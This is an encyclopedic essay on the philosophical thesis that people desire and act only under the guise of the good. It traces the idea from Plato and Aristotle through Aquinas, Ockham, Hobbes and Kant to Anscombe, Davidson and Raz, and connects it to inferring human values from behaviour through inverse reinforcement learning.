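# Acting for the apparent good, and inferring human values from behaviour

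## The claim, and the problem of reading values from behaviour

The guise of the good is the thesis that whatever a person desires or intentionally does, they see as good in some way. The idea goes back to Socrates, and most philosophers in history have accepted it, according to the University of Tartu's notice of *The Guise of the Good* (2023), Francesco Orsi's history of the thesis. The thesis concerns the apparent good, meaning what a person takes to be good, whether or not it is. If it is true, then what people do is evidence of what they value. Such evidence matters to economists and computer scientists, who build models and machines meant to infer people's values from their behaviour.

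### Gin and petrol

*Internal and External Reasons* (Bernard Williams, 1979) describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in front of him is gin, when it is petrol. If he mixes it with tonic and drinks it, an observer who judged his values only by what he drank could wrongly conclude that he values drinking petrol.

Suppose a man pours petrol into a glass, thinking he is making a gin and tonic. His actions are evidence that he likes gin, but someone who recorded only what went into the glass would have to conclude that he likes petrol. Hardly anyone would draw that conclusion, because most people would also ask what he thought he was doing.

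The man wants to drink what is in this bottle, and he also wants to drink gin. He has the first desire only because he falsely believes the bottle contains gin. If somebody told him the truth, he would lose that desire but still want gin. An observer trying to learn what he values needs to identify the desire for gin, although his behaviour shows the desire for the bottle's contents more directly.

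Williams asked whether the man has a reason to drink the petrol. It is odd to say that he does, but if he drinks it, we would explain this in the same way as if his belief were true, by saying that he wanted gin and thought this was gin. Williams concluded that the man has no reason to drink it, though he thinks he does, and that he acts rationally relative to his false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) sets out the terms most philosophers now use for this distinction. A normative reason is a consideration that favours an action, and a motivating reason is a consideration for which somebody acts. The man has a motivating reason to drink the petrol but no normative one.

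The example resembles a real case. A New Zealand newspaper report, *A Fatal Drink*, describes an inquest into the death of a sergeant who had drunk petrol from a bottle he believed contained gin.

The example shows that nobody can infer a person's values from their behaviour without some idea of what the person believes. This holds whether or not the guise of the good is true. The example is not an argument for that thesis, which Williams rejected. In Orsi's reconstruction of his view, in *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*, it takes an extra step to get from wanting something to thinking it good.

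### What the thesis is

*The Guise of the Good* (Orsi, 2015), a survey of the modern debate, starts with something Orsi did while writing it. He went to the medicine cabinet, put drops in his eyes and went back to work. A brain scientist could explain the movements of his body. Someone else could say that his doctor had told him to use the drops and that he was brought up to do what doctors say. A third explanation is that his eyes felt tired and he thought drops would be a good idea. Orsi argues that any explanation of why he did it must include this third one, because using the drops made sense to him at the time. The thesis known as the guise of the good turns this observation into a general claim about desire and action.

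The agent has to see the good in the action. If the drops were good for his eyes but this played no part in his using them, the case would not fit the thesis. But he only needs to see some good in it. A woman who lights a cigarette may think smoking is a terrible idea on balance, and she still fits the thesis as long as the few minutes of calm look good to her. Defenders of the thesis take this to be part of what desire and action are, not just how people usually behave.

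It also matters whether people desire things because they seem good or call them good because they desire them. Thomas Hobbes held the second view, which makes the thesis true but trivial. Tenenbaum (2013), in *Guise of the Good*, notes that Hobbes's view runs against the traditional motive for holding the thesis. On the traditional view, desire and action have an aim that is at least partly independent of them, much as belief aims at truth.

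Philosophers have used the thesis to answer three questions, and a person can accept it as an answer to one but not another.

Tenenbaum holds that a desire is an appearance of the good. When someone wants a drink, the drink looks good to them, roughly as things look to the eye, whatever they go on to conclude about it. Jennifer Hawkins defends a similar claim about desire but leaves intentional action aside.

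An intentional action is one for which the agent can usually give a reason. Donald Davidson held that, from the agent's point of view, there is always something to be said for such an action. In Joseph Raz's version of the thesis, to intend something is, in part, to believe that it has some value. Raz does not extend this to desires, so on his account a person could crave something in which they saw no good at all.

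The thesis also bears on how one person makes sense of another. Elizabeth Anscombe tied intentional action to the question "Why?" in the sense where the answer gives the agent's reason, such as "to avoid arrest", rather than a remark about the pressure of a finger on a trigger. Tenenbaum writes that such an answer makes behaviour intelligible by showing how it aimed at something the agent saw as good. Orsi adds that the thesis can serve as a principle of charity. However strange somebody's behaviour is, others can begin to understand it by supposing that the person sees something good in it, even if they don't agree. This use of the thesis is the closest to the observer's task, and perhaps the least demanding, since a working rule for interpreting people can be useful even if it has exceptions.

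"Good" here stands for a range of more specific notions, among them the pleasant, the useful, the beautiful and the lesser evil. It does not mean "morally good", so an embezzler with no interest in morality may see a great deal of good in a second house. Tenenbaum points out that amoral people are no problem for the guise of the good, because a psychopath can pursue what he deems good without caring whether it is morally good. They are a problem for a different doctrine, motivational internalism, which is roughly the view that anyone who judges an act to be morally right has some motivation to do it.

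The thesis also leaves open what people ultimately want, unlike psychological hedonism, which holds that everyone always pursues their own pleasure. If hedonism were true, an observer would have only one thing to look for. But in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) lists fast cars, freedom of speech, the preservation of the tiger and a steady supply of HBO series among the things people value. These have no obvious single thing in common.

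### Mistakes of fact and mistakes about ends

Since the thesis is about how things look to the agent, it allows for error, and the error can enter at two places.

The man with the petrol makes a mistake of fact. There may be nothing wrong with wanting gin, but the bottle contains petrol. Orsi would make the same kind of mistake if he reached into the cabinet for soothing drops and took out an irritating saline solution.

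A person can know all the relevant facts and still be mistaken about ends. Imagine somebody who spends ten years ruining a former business partner, knowing how much it will hurt them both, and gets exactly what they wanted. If such revenge is worth nothing, this person wanted the wrong thing, and more information would not have helped. Orsi gives a milder example, in which he treats his tired eyes with a powerful antibiotic and prefers to ignore the side effects. He calls this a mistake of prudence. Relieving his eyes is a sensible end, but he gives it too much weight.

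Supplying the missing fact is a rough way to tell the two kinds apart, because the drinker would then put down the glass, while the avenger would carry on.

The test is only rough, because many desires depend on beliefs that an observer cannot see. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who values smoking only because he falsely believes that it has negligible effects on his health. He seems to care too little about his health, which would be a mistake about ends, but his mistake is one of fact. Williams observes that someone may also want a thing only because he has not imagined clearly enough what it would be like, and may lose the desire once he does. It is not obvious whether such a person lacked a fact or had a bad end.

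Some philosophers would also question how many mistakes about ends there are. Williams considers a person who needs medicine but has no interest in his health. He holds that if this indifference rests on no false belief, and no deliberation from what the man does care about would change it, the man has no reason to take the medicine, at least in the sense of "reason" that depends on a person's own motives. It is then hard to say what mistake the man has made. Williams adds that people can seldom know that someone fits this description. Anyone who thinks health is good whether or not a person cares about it will say that the man fails to recognise something good.

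### Working backwards

The man's act of pouring the drink depends on what he values (gin), what he believes (that this is gin), and how he decides what to do based on these, which might be careful or hasty. An observer sees only the pouring. Inferring the value from the act is an inverse problem, which means inferring causes from their effects. It is hard because several combinations of values, beliefs and ways of deciding would have led to the same act.

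De Font-Reaulx gives a supermarket version of the problem. Ben takes a can of anchovies from the shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains tuna. The act is the same in both cases, so studying it more closely won't show which is true, but other knowledge about Ben might. If the observer already knows that Ben hates anchovies, a mistake becomes the more likely explanation. This kind of reasoning can be expressed in numbers. In the petrol case, the observer would weigh how rare a taste for petrol is against how rare it is to mistake petrol for gin.

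Machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data, has terms for this problem. A policy (π) is a rule that gives, for each situation, what an agent does or how likely it is to do each thing. It covers situations that have not come up, so it includes what the man would do if he smelled the glass first. A reward function (R) gives a numerical score to each action in each situation, and represents what the agent values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses the term planner (p) for whatever turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the agent's errors and biases.

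Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. It is called inverse because in reinforcement learning a programmer supplies the reward function and a machine learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace IRL to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, and show that economists had independently developed much the same approach. The largest published application they know of used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery when they choose a route.

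The man with the bottle can be described in this vocabulary in more than one way. Armstrong and Mindermann count false beliefs among the shortcomings of human planning, so in their terms he pours a glass of petrol because his reward function scores gin highly and his planner includes the false belief that the petrol is gin. But he would also pour the petrol if his reward function scored petrol highly and his planner included no false beliefs. Rawat and Rust keep beliefs separate from the reward function and assume that people choose whatever maximises expected reward given their beliefs, with random disturbances that make the choices look partly random. On either approach, the observer has to make some assumption about the man's errors before drawing any conclusion about his values.

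A reward function is a set of numbers that accounts for choices, and its definition makes no reference to the good. De Font-Reaulx uses the word "value" for what IRL tries to find, but tells readers that they may substitute "desire" or "preference". The substitution makes little difference to someone who accepts the guise of the good, the thesis that anyone who desires a thing or pursues it on purpose sees some good in it. On that view, an intentional action is a sign of something the person values. For someone who rejects the thesis, a method could identify exactly what moves a person without showing whether the person sees anything good in it.

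The thesis supports only a fairly weak conclusion. If the man poured the drink on purpose, he saw some good in drinking what he took to be in the glass. It does not follow that he was after the taste, the alcohol or an excuse to stay at the party, or that he thought a drink was the best thing he could have had. IRL has to score how much better one option is than another, so it also assumes that people are fairly effective at getting what they want. The inference also works only for things done on purpose. If the man had knocked the bottle over with his elbow, he would have shown nothing about his values, so the observer first has to separate actions from accidents.

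An observer who gets all of this right may still not know how to help. A machine that has inferred that the man wants gin should presumably take the glass away, but De Font-Reaulx leaves open what it should do for the smoker, who wants a cigarette now but would not want it if he knew what smoking does.

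## From Socrates to Kant: desire and the apparent good

There are two ways to describe a smoker who would not want his cigarette if he knew what smoking does. Either he wants something bad, or he wants something good and is wrong about where to find it. Socrates, as Plato portrays him, always preferred the second kind of description.

### Nobody wants to be miserable

In Plato's *Meno* (available in English from the online library Perseus), a young man called Meno proposes that virtue is desiring honourable things and being able to get them. Socrates asks whether this means that some people desire bad things. Meno thinks so, and adds that some of them mistake the bad things for good ones, while others know that they are bad.

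Socrates deals quickly with the people who make a mistake. They are after what they suppose to be good, so they really desire the good. For the people who know what they are doing, he needs a longer argument:

1. To desire a thing is to want to have it.
2. Someone who knows that a bad thing harms whoever gets it knows that it will harm him.
3. Harm makes people miserable, in proportion to how great it is.
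4. Nobody wants to be miserable.
5. So nobody desires what they know to be bad.

Meno gives in. Socrates concludes that everyone desires good, so this desire can't be what makes one man more virtuous than another.

The last step is doubtful. A smoker may know that cigarettes will harm him and want one anyway, without wanting the harm. People don't automatically want all the known consequences of what they want. Socrates could reply that anyone who fully grasped the misery ahead would lose the desire, but that is a further claim about human psychology, and he doesn't argue for it here.

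The argument also takes "bad" to mean bad for the person who gets the thing. Someone who ruins a former business partner, knowing that it will hurt them both, seems to be a counterexample. Socrates would presumably say that this person thinks the revenge is worth the harm they will suffer, and so expects to be better off overall. That may often be true, but somebody would have to show that it always is.

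### What the tyrant wants

In Plato's *Gorgias* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1925), Socrates argues with Polus, an admirer of orators. Polus thinks orators are powerful because, like tyrants, they can kill, exile or rob anyone they please. Socrates answers that orators and tyrants have the least power of anyone in their cities, because they do almost nothing they wish, even though they do whatever they think best.

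Polus calls this monstrous. Socrates defends it with ordinary examples in the exchange that follows (also on Perseus). A patient who swallows a painful medicine wants to be healthy, and a merchant who risks a sea voyage wants to be rich. Neither wants the pain or the danger. Walking and sailing, like sticks and stones, are neither good nor bad in themselves, and people walk and sail for the sake of good things. Socrates treats killing and exiling in the same way. A tyrant has somebody killed because he thinks it will make him better off. If he is wrong, he has done what he thought fit but not what he wished.

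Socrates changes his position in the course of this argument. He first says that people who act for the sake of an end don't wish for the act at all, which would mean that nobody ever wants to take medicine. A little later he says that people do wish for such acts when the acts are beneficial. He needs the later version to distinguish the successful tyrant from the mistaken one.

The word "want" has two senses here. In the everyday sense, which Polus has in mind, a tyrant who orders an execution wants it to happen. In Socrates's sense, people want what is really good for them and whatever really leads to it, so they can be wrong about what they want. His sense seems natural enough for the man who pours petrol thinking it is gin, since most people would agree that he didn't want what was in the glass.

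It is much less natural for Polus's own example, Archelaus. He took the throne of Macedonia by murdering his uncle and cousin, then threw his seven-year-old brother down a well and told the boy's mother that he had fallen in while chasing a goose. Archelaus knew what he was doing, and he got the throne. We can say that he didn't get what he wanted only if we believe that injustice ruins the life of the unjust person. Socrates believes this, but Polus thinks it absurd.

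### Aristotle's dilemma

Aristotle opens his *Nicomachean Ethics* by claiming that every art, inquiry, action and choice aims at some good. Medicine aims at health and shipbuilding at a ship. Some ends serve others, as bridle-making serves riding and riding serves military strategy. If people chose everything for the sake of something else, he argues, the series would never end and desire would be empty, so he looks for something they want for its own sake. *Aristotle Nicomachean Ethics 1.1 1094a1ff*, a set of lecture notes on the passage, asks what would be so bad about an endless series, and compares it to the "lather, rinse, repeat" instructions for shampoo.

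Even if the series has to stop somewhere, it can stop at different places for different actions, just as every letter has an address without all letters having the same one. The guise of the good requires only the weaker claim that each action aims at some good or other.

In the third book, Aristotle asks whether the object of wish is the good or the apparent good. By wish he means the desire for an end, such as health, whereas appetite concerns pleasure and pain. Each answer has an awkward consequence.

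Suppose a man chooses revenge, and revenge is worthless. If people wish only for what is good, he did not wish for the revenge he chose, which is very close to what Socrates said about the tyrant. If people wish for what seems good to them, he did wish for it, but then wish has no natural object. Nothing would be the proper thing to wish for, because different and sometimes contrary things seem good to different people.

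Aristotle's solution is that the good is the object of wish "absolutely and in truth", while for each person the object is the apparent good. He compares this to health. Truly wholesome foods are those that are wholesome for a body in good condition, although other foods may suit a sick body. A feverish man's judgement about what is sweet or hot doesn't show that there is no truth about either. Likewise, what seems good to a good person really is good, while a bad person may wish for anything. Aristotle blames most errors on pleasure, which looks good even when it isn't.

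This solution seems to deserve the attention it has had, because it allows a wish to be wrong. The avenger does wish for revenge, but there is something wrong with his wish. The solution helps less if we don't already know which people are good. Aristotle calls the good person the "norm and measure" of what is noble and pleasant, but he also says that this person sees the truth, which suggests that the truth doesn't depend on the good person seeing it.

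Aristotle then considers the objection that if everyone pursues what seems good to them, and nobody controls how things seem, it is hard to see how anyone could be to blame for acting badly. He replies that people help to form their own characters by what they repeatedly do, and so are partly responsible for what seems good to them. He adds that if they aren't, good people deserve no credit for acting well either.

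Aristotle does excuse some ignorance. A man who sets off a catapult when he only meant to show how it worked, or who kills a sick man with a drink meant to save him, has acted involuntarily, provided he regrets it, because he was ignorant of the circumstances. Aristotle does not excuse ignorance of what is worth pursuing, because he thinks this kind of ignorance makes people wicked. His distinction is roughly the one between mistakes of fact and mistakes about ends.

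### Aquinas and the goodness of being

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, stated the thesis in the Latin formula that medieval philosophers usually used, saying that whatever people will, they will *sub ratione boni*, under the aspect of the good. His argument in *The Objects of the Will*, a part of his *Summa Theologiae*, starts from appetite in general. An appetite is an inclination towards something. A thing inclines only towards what is like it and suits it. Everything that exists is good in so far as it exists. So every inclination is towards some good, including the will, which is a rational appetite.

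Aristotle and Aquinas thought that anything that exists is good to some degree, a view few people today would accept. Willows (2022), in *Good, Actually*, explains their reasoning. They understood all change as a move from potentiality to actuality, as when a bean that could become a beanstalk becomes one. They held that a thing is more fully actual the more completely it realises its own nature, and they identified this with its good. Since acting makes something actual, they concluded that every action is directed at a good. They applied this principle to plants, planets and internal organs as well as to people.

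The guise of the good is about how things look to an agent, so it does not cover the motion of a planet. Aquinas argues that a plant's natural inclination follows from the form it actually has and tends towards a real good, whereas animals and people incline towards what they apprehend, and can apprehend it wrongly. So a person can will something that isn't good, but only if they apprehend it as good. One objection is that a power such as sight takes in both black and white, so the will should extend to the bad as well as the good. Aquinas answers that the will does extend to the bad, but by avoiding it.

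Willows considers a critic who accepts that all things tend towards the good but says a person could still believe an act entirely bad and choose it for that reason. Willows replies that the older metaphysics rules this out, because appetite is the power that moves a living thing and so must tend towards the good, as all movement does. He argues that the thesis is weaker without this metaphysics. He may be right, but the metaphysics requires the strong assumption that everything in the universe has a goal.

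Modern philosophers often call the thesis *sub specie boni*, "under the guise of the good", which can sound as if the good were always a disguise. Orsi (2026), in *Sub Specie Boni, Sub Ratione Boni*, found *sub specie boni* only six times in Aquinas, against 69 for *sub ratione boni*, and almost always where something bad deceptively looks good. In one of these passages, a man knows that fornication is bad in general but judges that this act, now, is good for him. Orsi also points out that Aquinas requires more than a general belief that something is good. The person must see it as suitable for himself, which would explain how someone can sincerely agree that learning Greek is good without ever feeling moved to learn it.

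### Scotus and Ockham

According to Soliani (2023), in *Velle malum sub ratione mali*, John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan who wrote a generation after Aquinas, thought the formula true but unproved, though interpreters disagree about this. His doubts came from his view of freedom. He followed Anselm of Canterbury in distinguishing an affection for one's own advantage, which works by necessity, from an affection for justice, which is free. Because he thought natural necessity and freedom exclude each other, he could not accept that the will is bound by nature to the good in general. In his view, the will can refuse what the intellect puts before it, or not act at all.

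Scotus also described a sin of pure malice. Most sinners act from passion or error, but this one sins through freedom alone. Scotus says that he need not want evil for its own sake. On Soliani's reading, he makes the exercise of his own freedom his highest good, so there is still something he sees as good.

William of Ockham, another Franciscan, went further. In a passage Orsi quotes, Ockham says the will can choose something bad that is "neither really nor apparently good". It can also reject a good thing that does not even seem bad. Valentin Braekman likewise says that Ockham denied the principle, while Scotus seems to accept it. Theologians were still debating Ockham's view in 1597, when Francisco Suárez criticised it.

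A follower of Aquinas can ask Ockham why the will chose this bad thing when it could have chosen anything else. The answer "because it was free to" is true of every choice, so it doesn't explain this one. Ockham's side can reply that if people only choose what looks good to them, a sinner has been misled and needs correcting more than blaming, a worry Aristotle had already faced. The dispute matters because, if Ockham is right, the fact that someone did something on purpose does not show that they saw any good in it.

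### Good because desired

Thomas Hobbes and Baruch Spinoza kept the link between desire and the good but reversed the explanation. Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that a man calls good whatever he desires, and that nothing is simply and absolutely good. Spinoza wrote in a note to Part 3, Proposition 9 of his *Ethics* (1677) that we judge things to be good because we want them, rather than the reverse. Matthew Kisner devotes a chapter to this note in Orsi, Pink and colleagues' collection *The Modern Guise of the Good*.

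Hobbes can still say, like Aristotle, that everyone desires what they take to be good, but in his account this no longer explains the desire. Suppose that a man wants to see his neighbour ruined. Aristotle would say that he wants the ruin because it looks good to him, though it isn't. Hobbes would say that he calls it good because he wants it. Since calling the ruin good then adds nothing to wanting it, modern critics object that this version of the thesis is trivial.

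The reversal also changes what counts as a mistake. Hobbes calls a course of action an "apparent good" when its consequences, as far as the person can see, contain more good than evil. People can foresee consequences wrongly, so the man with the petrol is still mistaken. But if an avenger wants revenge more than anything else, and has foreseen everything that will come of it, Hobbes has no standard independent of anyone's desires by which revenge could be a bad goal.

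In the fourth part of the *Ethics*, Spinoza defines the good as what we certainly know to be useful to us. A miser judges money to be the best of things because he craves it, but he is wrong if it isn't useful to him. So Spinoza thinks that our judgements of good follow our desires but can be mistaken.

### Kant and the old formula

In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant discusses what he calls an old formula of the schools: we desire nothing except under the aspect of the good, and shun nothing except under the aspect of the bad. He thinks philosophers have often used it correctly, but that it has also often harmed philosophy because its terms are ambiguous.

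Part of the trouble is that Latin has one word, *bonum*, where German has two. *Das Gute* is what reason judges to be good, and *das Wohl* is a person's well-being. *Malum* likewise covers both evil and woe. Kant gives the example of a Stoic who cried out, in the worst pains of gout, that he would never admit that pain was an evil. People might laugh at him, Kant says, but he was right, because the pain was bad for him but did not make him a worse man. Similarly, a patient who submits to surgery feels it as bad but judges by reason that it is good.

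Kant considers the formula very doubtful at best if it means that people only ever pursue their own well-being, but certain if it means that, so far as reason directs us, we want only what we judge to be good.

In a footnote, Kant points out a further ambiguity, which divides Spinoza from Aristotle. To desire something under the aspect of the good may mean that we think of it as good because we desire it, or that we desire it because we think of it as good. The thought of the good comes before the desire and determines it only in the second case. Kant himself holds that the moral law comes earlier still. What is good depends on the law, so nobody can derive the law from a prior idea of the good.

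If the moral law settles what is good, it isn't obvious that a man who lies to get a loan wills anything under the aspect of the good. Scholars have debated whether Kant meant the formula to cover only morally good actions. Carvalho (2023) argues that it also covers immoral ones, because rational beings act on principles even when they act badly. The liar might act on the principle of putting his own interests first, and so treat them as a reason for lying. On this reading he sees his lie as good, but by the moral law he is mistaken.

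## Why modern philosophers hold that action aims at the good

Few philosophers now share Aquinas's belief that everything in nature tends towards some good. Most philosophers who still accept the guise of the good start from a narrower question, such as what it takes to act on purpose or for a reason.

### Anscombe and the saucer of mud

The best-known modern argument comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). According to Wiseman, in *G. E. M. Anscombe*, Davidson called this book the most important work on action since Aristotle. The argument runs roughly as follows:

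1. An action is intentional when a certain question "Why?" applies to it, namely the one that asks for the agent's reason.
2. An answer often invites the same question again. A woman is looking for her keys because she wants to drive to the coast, and we can ask why she wants to go there.
3. The questions come to an end only when she describes what she wants in a way that shows what is desirable about it, for example by saying that it is pleasant by the sea.
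4. So anyone who wants something, and acts to get it, sees it as desirable in some respect.

Anscombe allows that people sometimes do things for "no particular reason", so the argument is only about actions for which the agent can give a reason.

The third step matters most, because someone could accept the first two and still hold that the questions stop wherever the person's wants happen to stop. Anscombe replies by imagining a man who says he wants a saucer of mud, but not for any purpose. She thinks anyone talking to him would try to find out what seemed desirable about the mud. If he answered that philosophers have shown anything can be an object of desire, and that he merely happens to want this, she would call it "fair nonsense".

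She also limits what counts as an answer. A person may be wrong to think that the mud has the good they see in it, but this good "must really be one of the many forms of good", as quoted in *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009). So the man can't satisfy her by saying that the mud is brown.

Tenenbaum finds the example hard to assess, because a saucer of mud is not the right kind of object for a desire. People want to do something, or want something to be the case. "She wants some food" is short for "she wants to eat some food". Perhaps the man's statement sounds like nonsense only because it is incomplete, just as it would be odd to say that he believes a saucer of mud.

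This is easy to fix, since the man could want to carry a saucer of mud around with him. A critic can then reply that his desire is unusual but perfectly coherent. We would certainly find him baffling, but people sometimes are, so it is less clear that he can't have the desire.

### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn described a man who turns on every radio he comes across. He doesn't do it to hear music or the news, or to make anything else happen. He is simply in a state that causes him to turn on radios. Quinn's example is a problem for the view that a desire is only a disposition to act:

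1. If a desire were only a disposition to act, this man would desire to turn on radios.
2. A desire to do something helps to make sense of doing it.
3. The man's disposition doesn't make any sense of turning on radios.
4. So a desire must be more than a disposition, and what the man lacks is any view of turning on radios as good.

Many people will agree that something is missing, but it is harder to show that the missing thing is a view of the act as good. Boswell (2018), in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, writes that the man most conspicuously lacks an idea of the point of doing it. A critic could accept this and say that a point is just a further goal, such as annoying the neighbours. The defender would then ask what the point of annoying them is, which returns us to Anscombe's series of questions. So Quinn gives good grounds for thinking that a mere push towards an act is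 not a reason for it, but he seems to need Anscombe's third step to show that what is missing is a view of the act as good.

According to Boswell, another difference between their arguments is that Anscombe asks whether what the man says about the mud makes sense to anybody, whereas Quinn's example is about whether an act makes sense to the person doing it. Boswell gives a real case in which it didn't. A man called Dave, who did not recall being sad at the time, was walking at night when he saw a car coming and knelt in front of it. He later said that this had "seemed to make perfect sense", but when the car stopped and the driver asked what he was doing, he had no idea. About 25 years later, he still couldn't explain it.

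Dave felt that he should kneel, but he couldn't see any point in it. Boswell takes this to show that an act is intelligible to the agent only if he sees some particular good in it, and that merely feeling he should do it isn't enough. If Dave later learned in therapy that he had been seeking his father's forgiveness, that would help to explain why he knelt, but it would not have been his reason in the full sense, because he had no access to it at the time.

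### Sage in the stew

Donald Davidson's argument is about how a desire supports an action. He imagines a cook who adds sage to a stew because he wants to improve its taste.

1. When someone acts for a reason, what they want and what they believe together support the action, much as premises support a conclusion.
2. The cook believes that adding sage will improve the taste.
3. What he wants to be true is that he improves the taste. But nothing interesting follows from this together with his belief about sage.
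4. Adding the premise "I want to improve the taste" doesn't help, because it describes his desire without expressing it.
5. "It is desirable to improve the taste" does help, because together with the belief it supports adding sage.
6. So the natural way to express a desire is to say that something is desirable, or that one ought to do it.

The third step is easier to see with a rival who wants to spoil the stew. He can have the same thoughts, that sage would improve the taste and that somebody improves it, and still leave the sage in the jar. The two cooks differ in their attitude to the improvement, and Davidson thinks a judgement of value expresses this attitude.

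The judgement has to be limited to one respect in which the act is desirable. If a guest is allergic to sage, adding it is still desirable in so far as it improves the taste, but the cook shouldn't add it. So the desire supplies one consideration in favour of the act, and the cook still has to decide whether it is enough.

Davidson's argument depends on the comparison with inference. If a desire simply pushed the cook towards the sage, a judgement of value would have no role. David Velleman discusses the passage in a 1992 paper, also called *The Guise of the Good*, and denies that desires have the justifying force Davidson gives them. John McDowell, in *What is the content of an intention in action?*, thinks that Davidson wrongly treats practical reasoning as reasoning towards the truth of a proposition, a mistake that Anscombe had already identified. Davidson and Anscombe may be close on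 the nature of desire, however. Hurley (2020), in *Davidson's Debt to Anscombe*, argues that Davidson followed her in taking desires to consist partly of judgements of value.

### Raz on reasons and value

Some philosophers think that people who act intentionally must know what they are doing, but needn't see any good in it. Frey (2023) lists Velleman and Kieran Setiya among them, and says that Davidson thought people must see some good in what they do intentionally, but needn't know they are doing it. Raz (2008), in *On the Guise of the Good*, starts from the agent's knowledge and tries to show that the agent must also see some good in the action. Knowledge isn't enough to make an action intentional, since a man who slips on the ice may know what is happening to him. When someone acts intentionally, their beliefs about the action lead them to do it and guide them until they finish. Raz thinks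 this means that they approve of the action in some respect, and that to approve of something is to see value in it.

He states the thesis in four propositions:

1. People perform intentional actions for reasons, as they see them.
2. To say what somebody intends is to identify central features of their reason.
3. Facts are reasons for an action because they show that it has some value.
4. So people act intentionally in, and because of, the belief that there is some good in what they do.

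Raz then considers two people who might deny having any such belief. A miner votes against management's plan to close a coal mine. Asked whether he has any hope of keeping it open, he says, "No hope. Just principles." Johnny, a grown man in the bath, says that he is a fish and slaps the water with his hand. Asked why, he says that this is what fish do.

The miner is the easier case. He thinks his vote will do no good, but he thinks his principles require it, and Raz counts this as one way for an act to have value. Johnny may be puzzled by the suggestion that what he did had any value. Raz replies that people believe many things they aren't thinking about. Raz himself believes his mother was 30 when he was born, but hadn't thought of it for some twenty years. Johnny might likewise believe there is some good in playing a fish, presumably because it is fun.

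Raz admits that the main evidence for Johnny's belief is the thesis itself. He compares this to inferring that Johnny believes his brother is unmarried from his belief that his brother is a bachelor. The comparison shows how someone who accepts the thesis can consistently describe Johnny, but it gives doubters no reason to accept the thesis.

Raz finds the first proposition too broad. People stroke their hair or scratch at a table on purpose but for no reason. A kleptomaniac who walks out of a supermarket with a tin of pickled gherkins may see no reason to take it. So Raz limits the thesis to actions done with what he calls an independent intention, which a person can have while not doing the thing, like an intention to fly to New York next week. Someone who sips water while thinking about something else needs no such intention.

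This makes the thesis more plausible but weakens the case for it. The thesis was supposed to explain what makes actions intentional, but now some intentional actions fall outside it. Raz answers that being intentional is a matter of degree. The idle hair-stroker isn't paying attention, and the kleptomaniac's condition imposes her goal on her, so he thinks both actions are intentional only in some respects. He adds that it would be worrying if a theory of action had no exceptions.

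Raz also discusses Jamie, who goes to the window to look at the victims of a horrible accident, knowing that the sight will disgust him. Jamie is paying attention and could have stayed away. Raz suggests that Jamie does see some good in looking, because it will relieve the tension of wondering, but disapproves of himself too much to admit it. This may be true of many people like Jamie, but it is hard to see what Jamie could say that would count against this explanation.

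Limited in this way, the thesis depends mostly on the claim that reasons show some value in an action. Suppose that Jill kills Jim. We might explain this by her jealousy, a sudden rage, or her wish to inherit his money. Jealousy and rage could also explain how she lost control and killed him by accident. Only the inheritance explains why she decided to kill him. Raz concludes that she must have taken the inheritance as a reason, and that this means seeing something worthwhile in the killing.

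An opponent could accept every step but the last. If Ben says he jumped because it was the only way to save his life, it would be strange to ask whether there was any good in that. Perhaps the fact that jumping would save him is already a complete reason, and talk of value adds nothing. Raz replies that this fact isn't always a reason. If people were waiting below to torture Ben and then kill him, he would have no reason to jump. So Ben must be able to tell when the fact is a reason, and Raz thinks this takes some understanding of the good that jumping would do.

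The opponent could still adopt what philosophers call the buck-passing account of value, which says that for something to be good is just for there to be reasons to want it or do it. Raz rejects this account because we can see that having friends is good without first asking whether there is any reason to make some. But someone who accepts the account can keep much of his conclusion. T. M. Scanlon accepts it and still holds that people act on what they see as reasons. Kirwin, in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, thinks that this keeps enough of the spirit of the original thesis. Setiya denies even Scanlon's claim about action, because he thinks a person can know the reason for which they are acting without taking it to be a good one.

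Raz also allows worse mistakes about the good than Anscombe seems to. His example is Brian, who beats up a man in the street because the man is a foreigner. When asked why that is a reason, Brian says it just is. What he is doing has no value, and he doesn't connect it with anything that does. Raz thinks Brian still treats the man's being a foreigner as a reason, because he can weigh it against other reasons. Anscombe would presumably keep asking "Why?" until Brian mentioned some real form of good.

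### Plants, cats and cakes

In *Goodness and Desire*, Boyle and Lavin (2010) accept Scanlon's conclusion from the radio example that desire has some connection with seeing a thing as good. But they think such examples mainly test our intuitions about the word "desire", and they want to show that desire must have this connection.

Boyle and Lavin argue against the popular view that an intentional action is a bodily movement with the right mental causes, such as a desire and a belief. On that view, it isn't obvious why the desire has to represent anything as good. They object that the desire to do something already involves the idea of doing it intentionally. If someone wants to go to the store and a powerful wind blows them there, they haven't done what they wanted to do. So using the desire to explain what an intentional action is would be circular.

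They begin instead with goal-directed activity in general:

1. Something acts towards a goal when it does a smaller thing because it is doing a larger one. A cat crouches because it is stalking a bird, and a man mixes eggs and flour because he is baking a cake. Rain doesn't fall past the treetops because it is watering the plants.
2. Explanations of this sort apply only to things of a kind that has its own ends, and whose powers maintain one another. An animal that eats can heal, and an animal that heals can go on finding food.
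3. These ends set a standard for members of the kind. A rosebush that never flowers is doing poorly.
4. In a rational agent, the explanation is true only if the agent takes it to be true. The man isn't mixing eggs in order to bake a cake unless he knows that he is.
5. He can't discover this by watching himself, because it isn't true until he accepts it. His grounds must be considerations in favour of mixing the eggs.
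6. Those considerations must eventually lead to some general end of creatures like him, and so to something he takes to be good.

This is recognisably Aquinas's argument, restricted to living things. It is the most ambitious of the arguments here, and Boyle and Lavin admit that it is not decisive at several points. Many philosophers would deny that belonging to a species sets standards for what its members do. Boyle and Lavin reply that if a creature pursues certain ends by its nature, falling short of them is a failure by its own standard.

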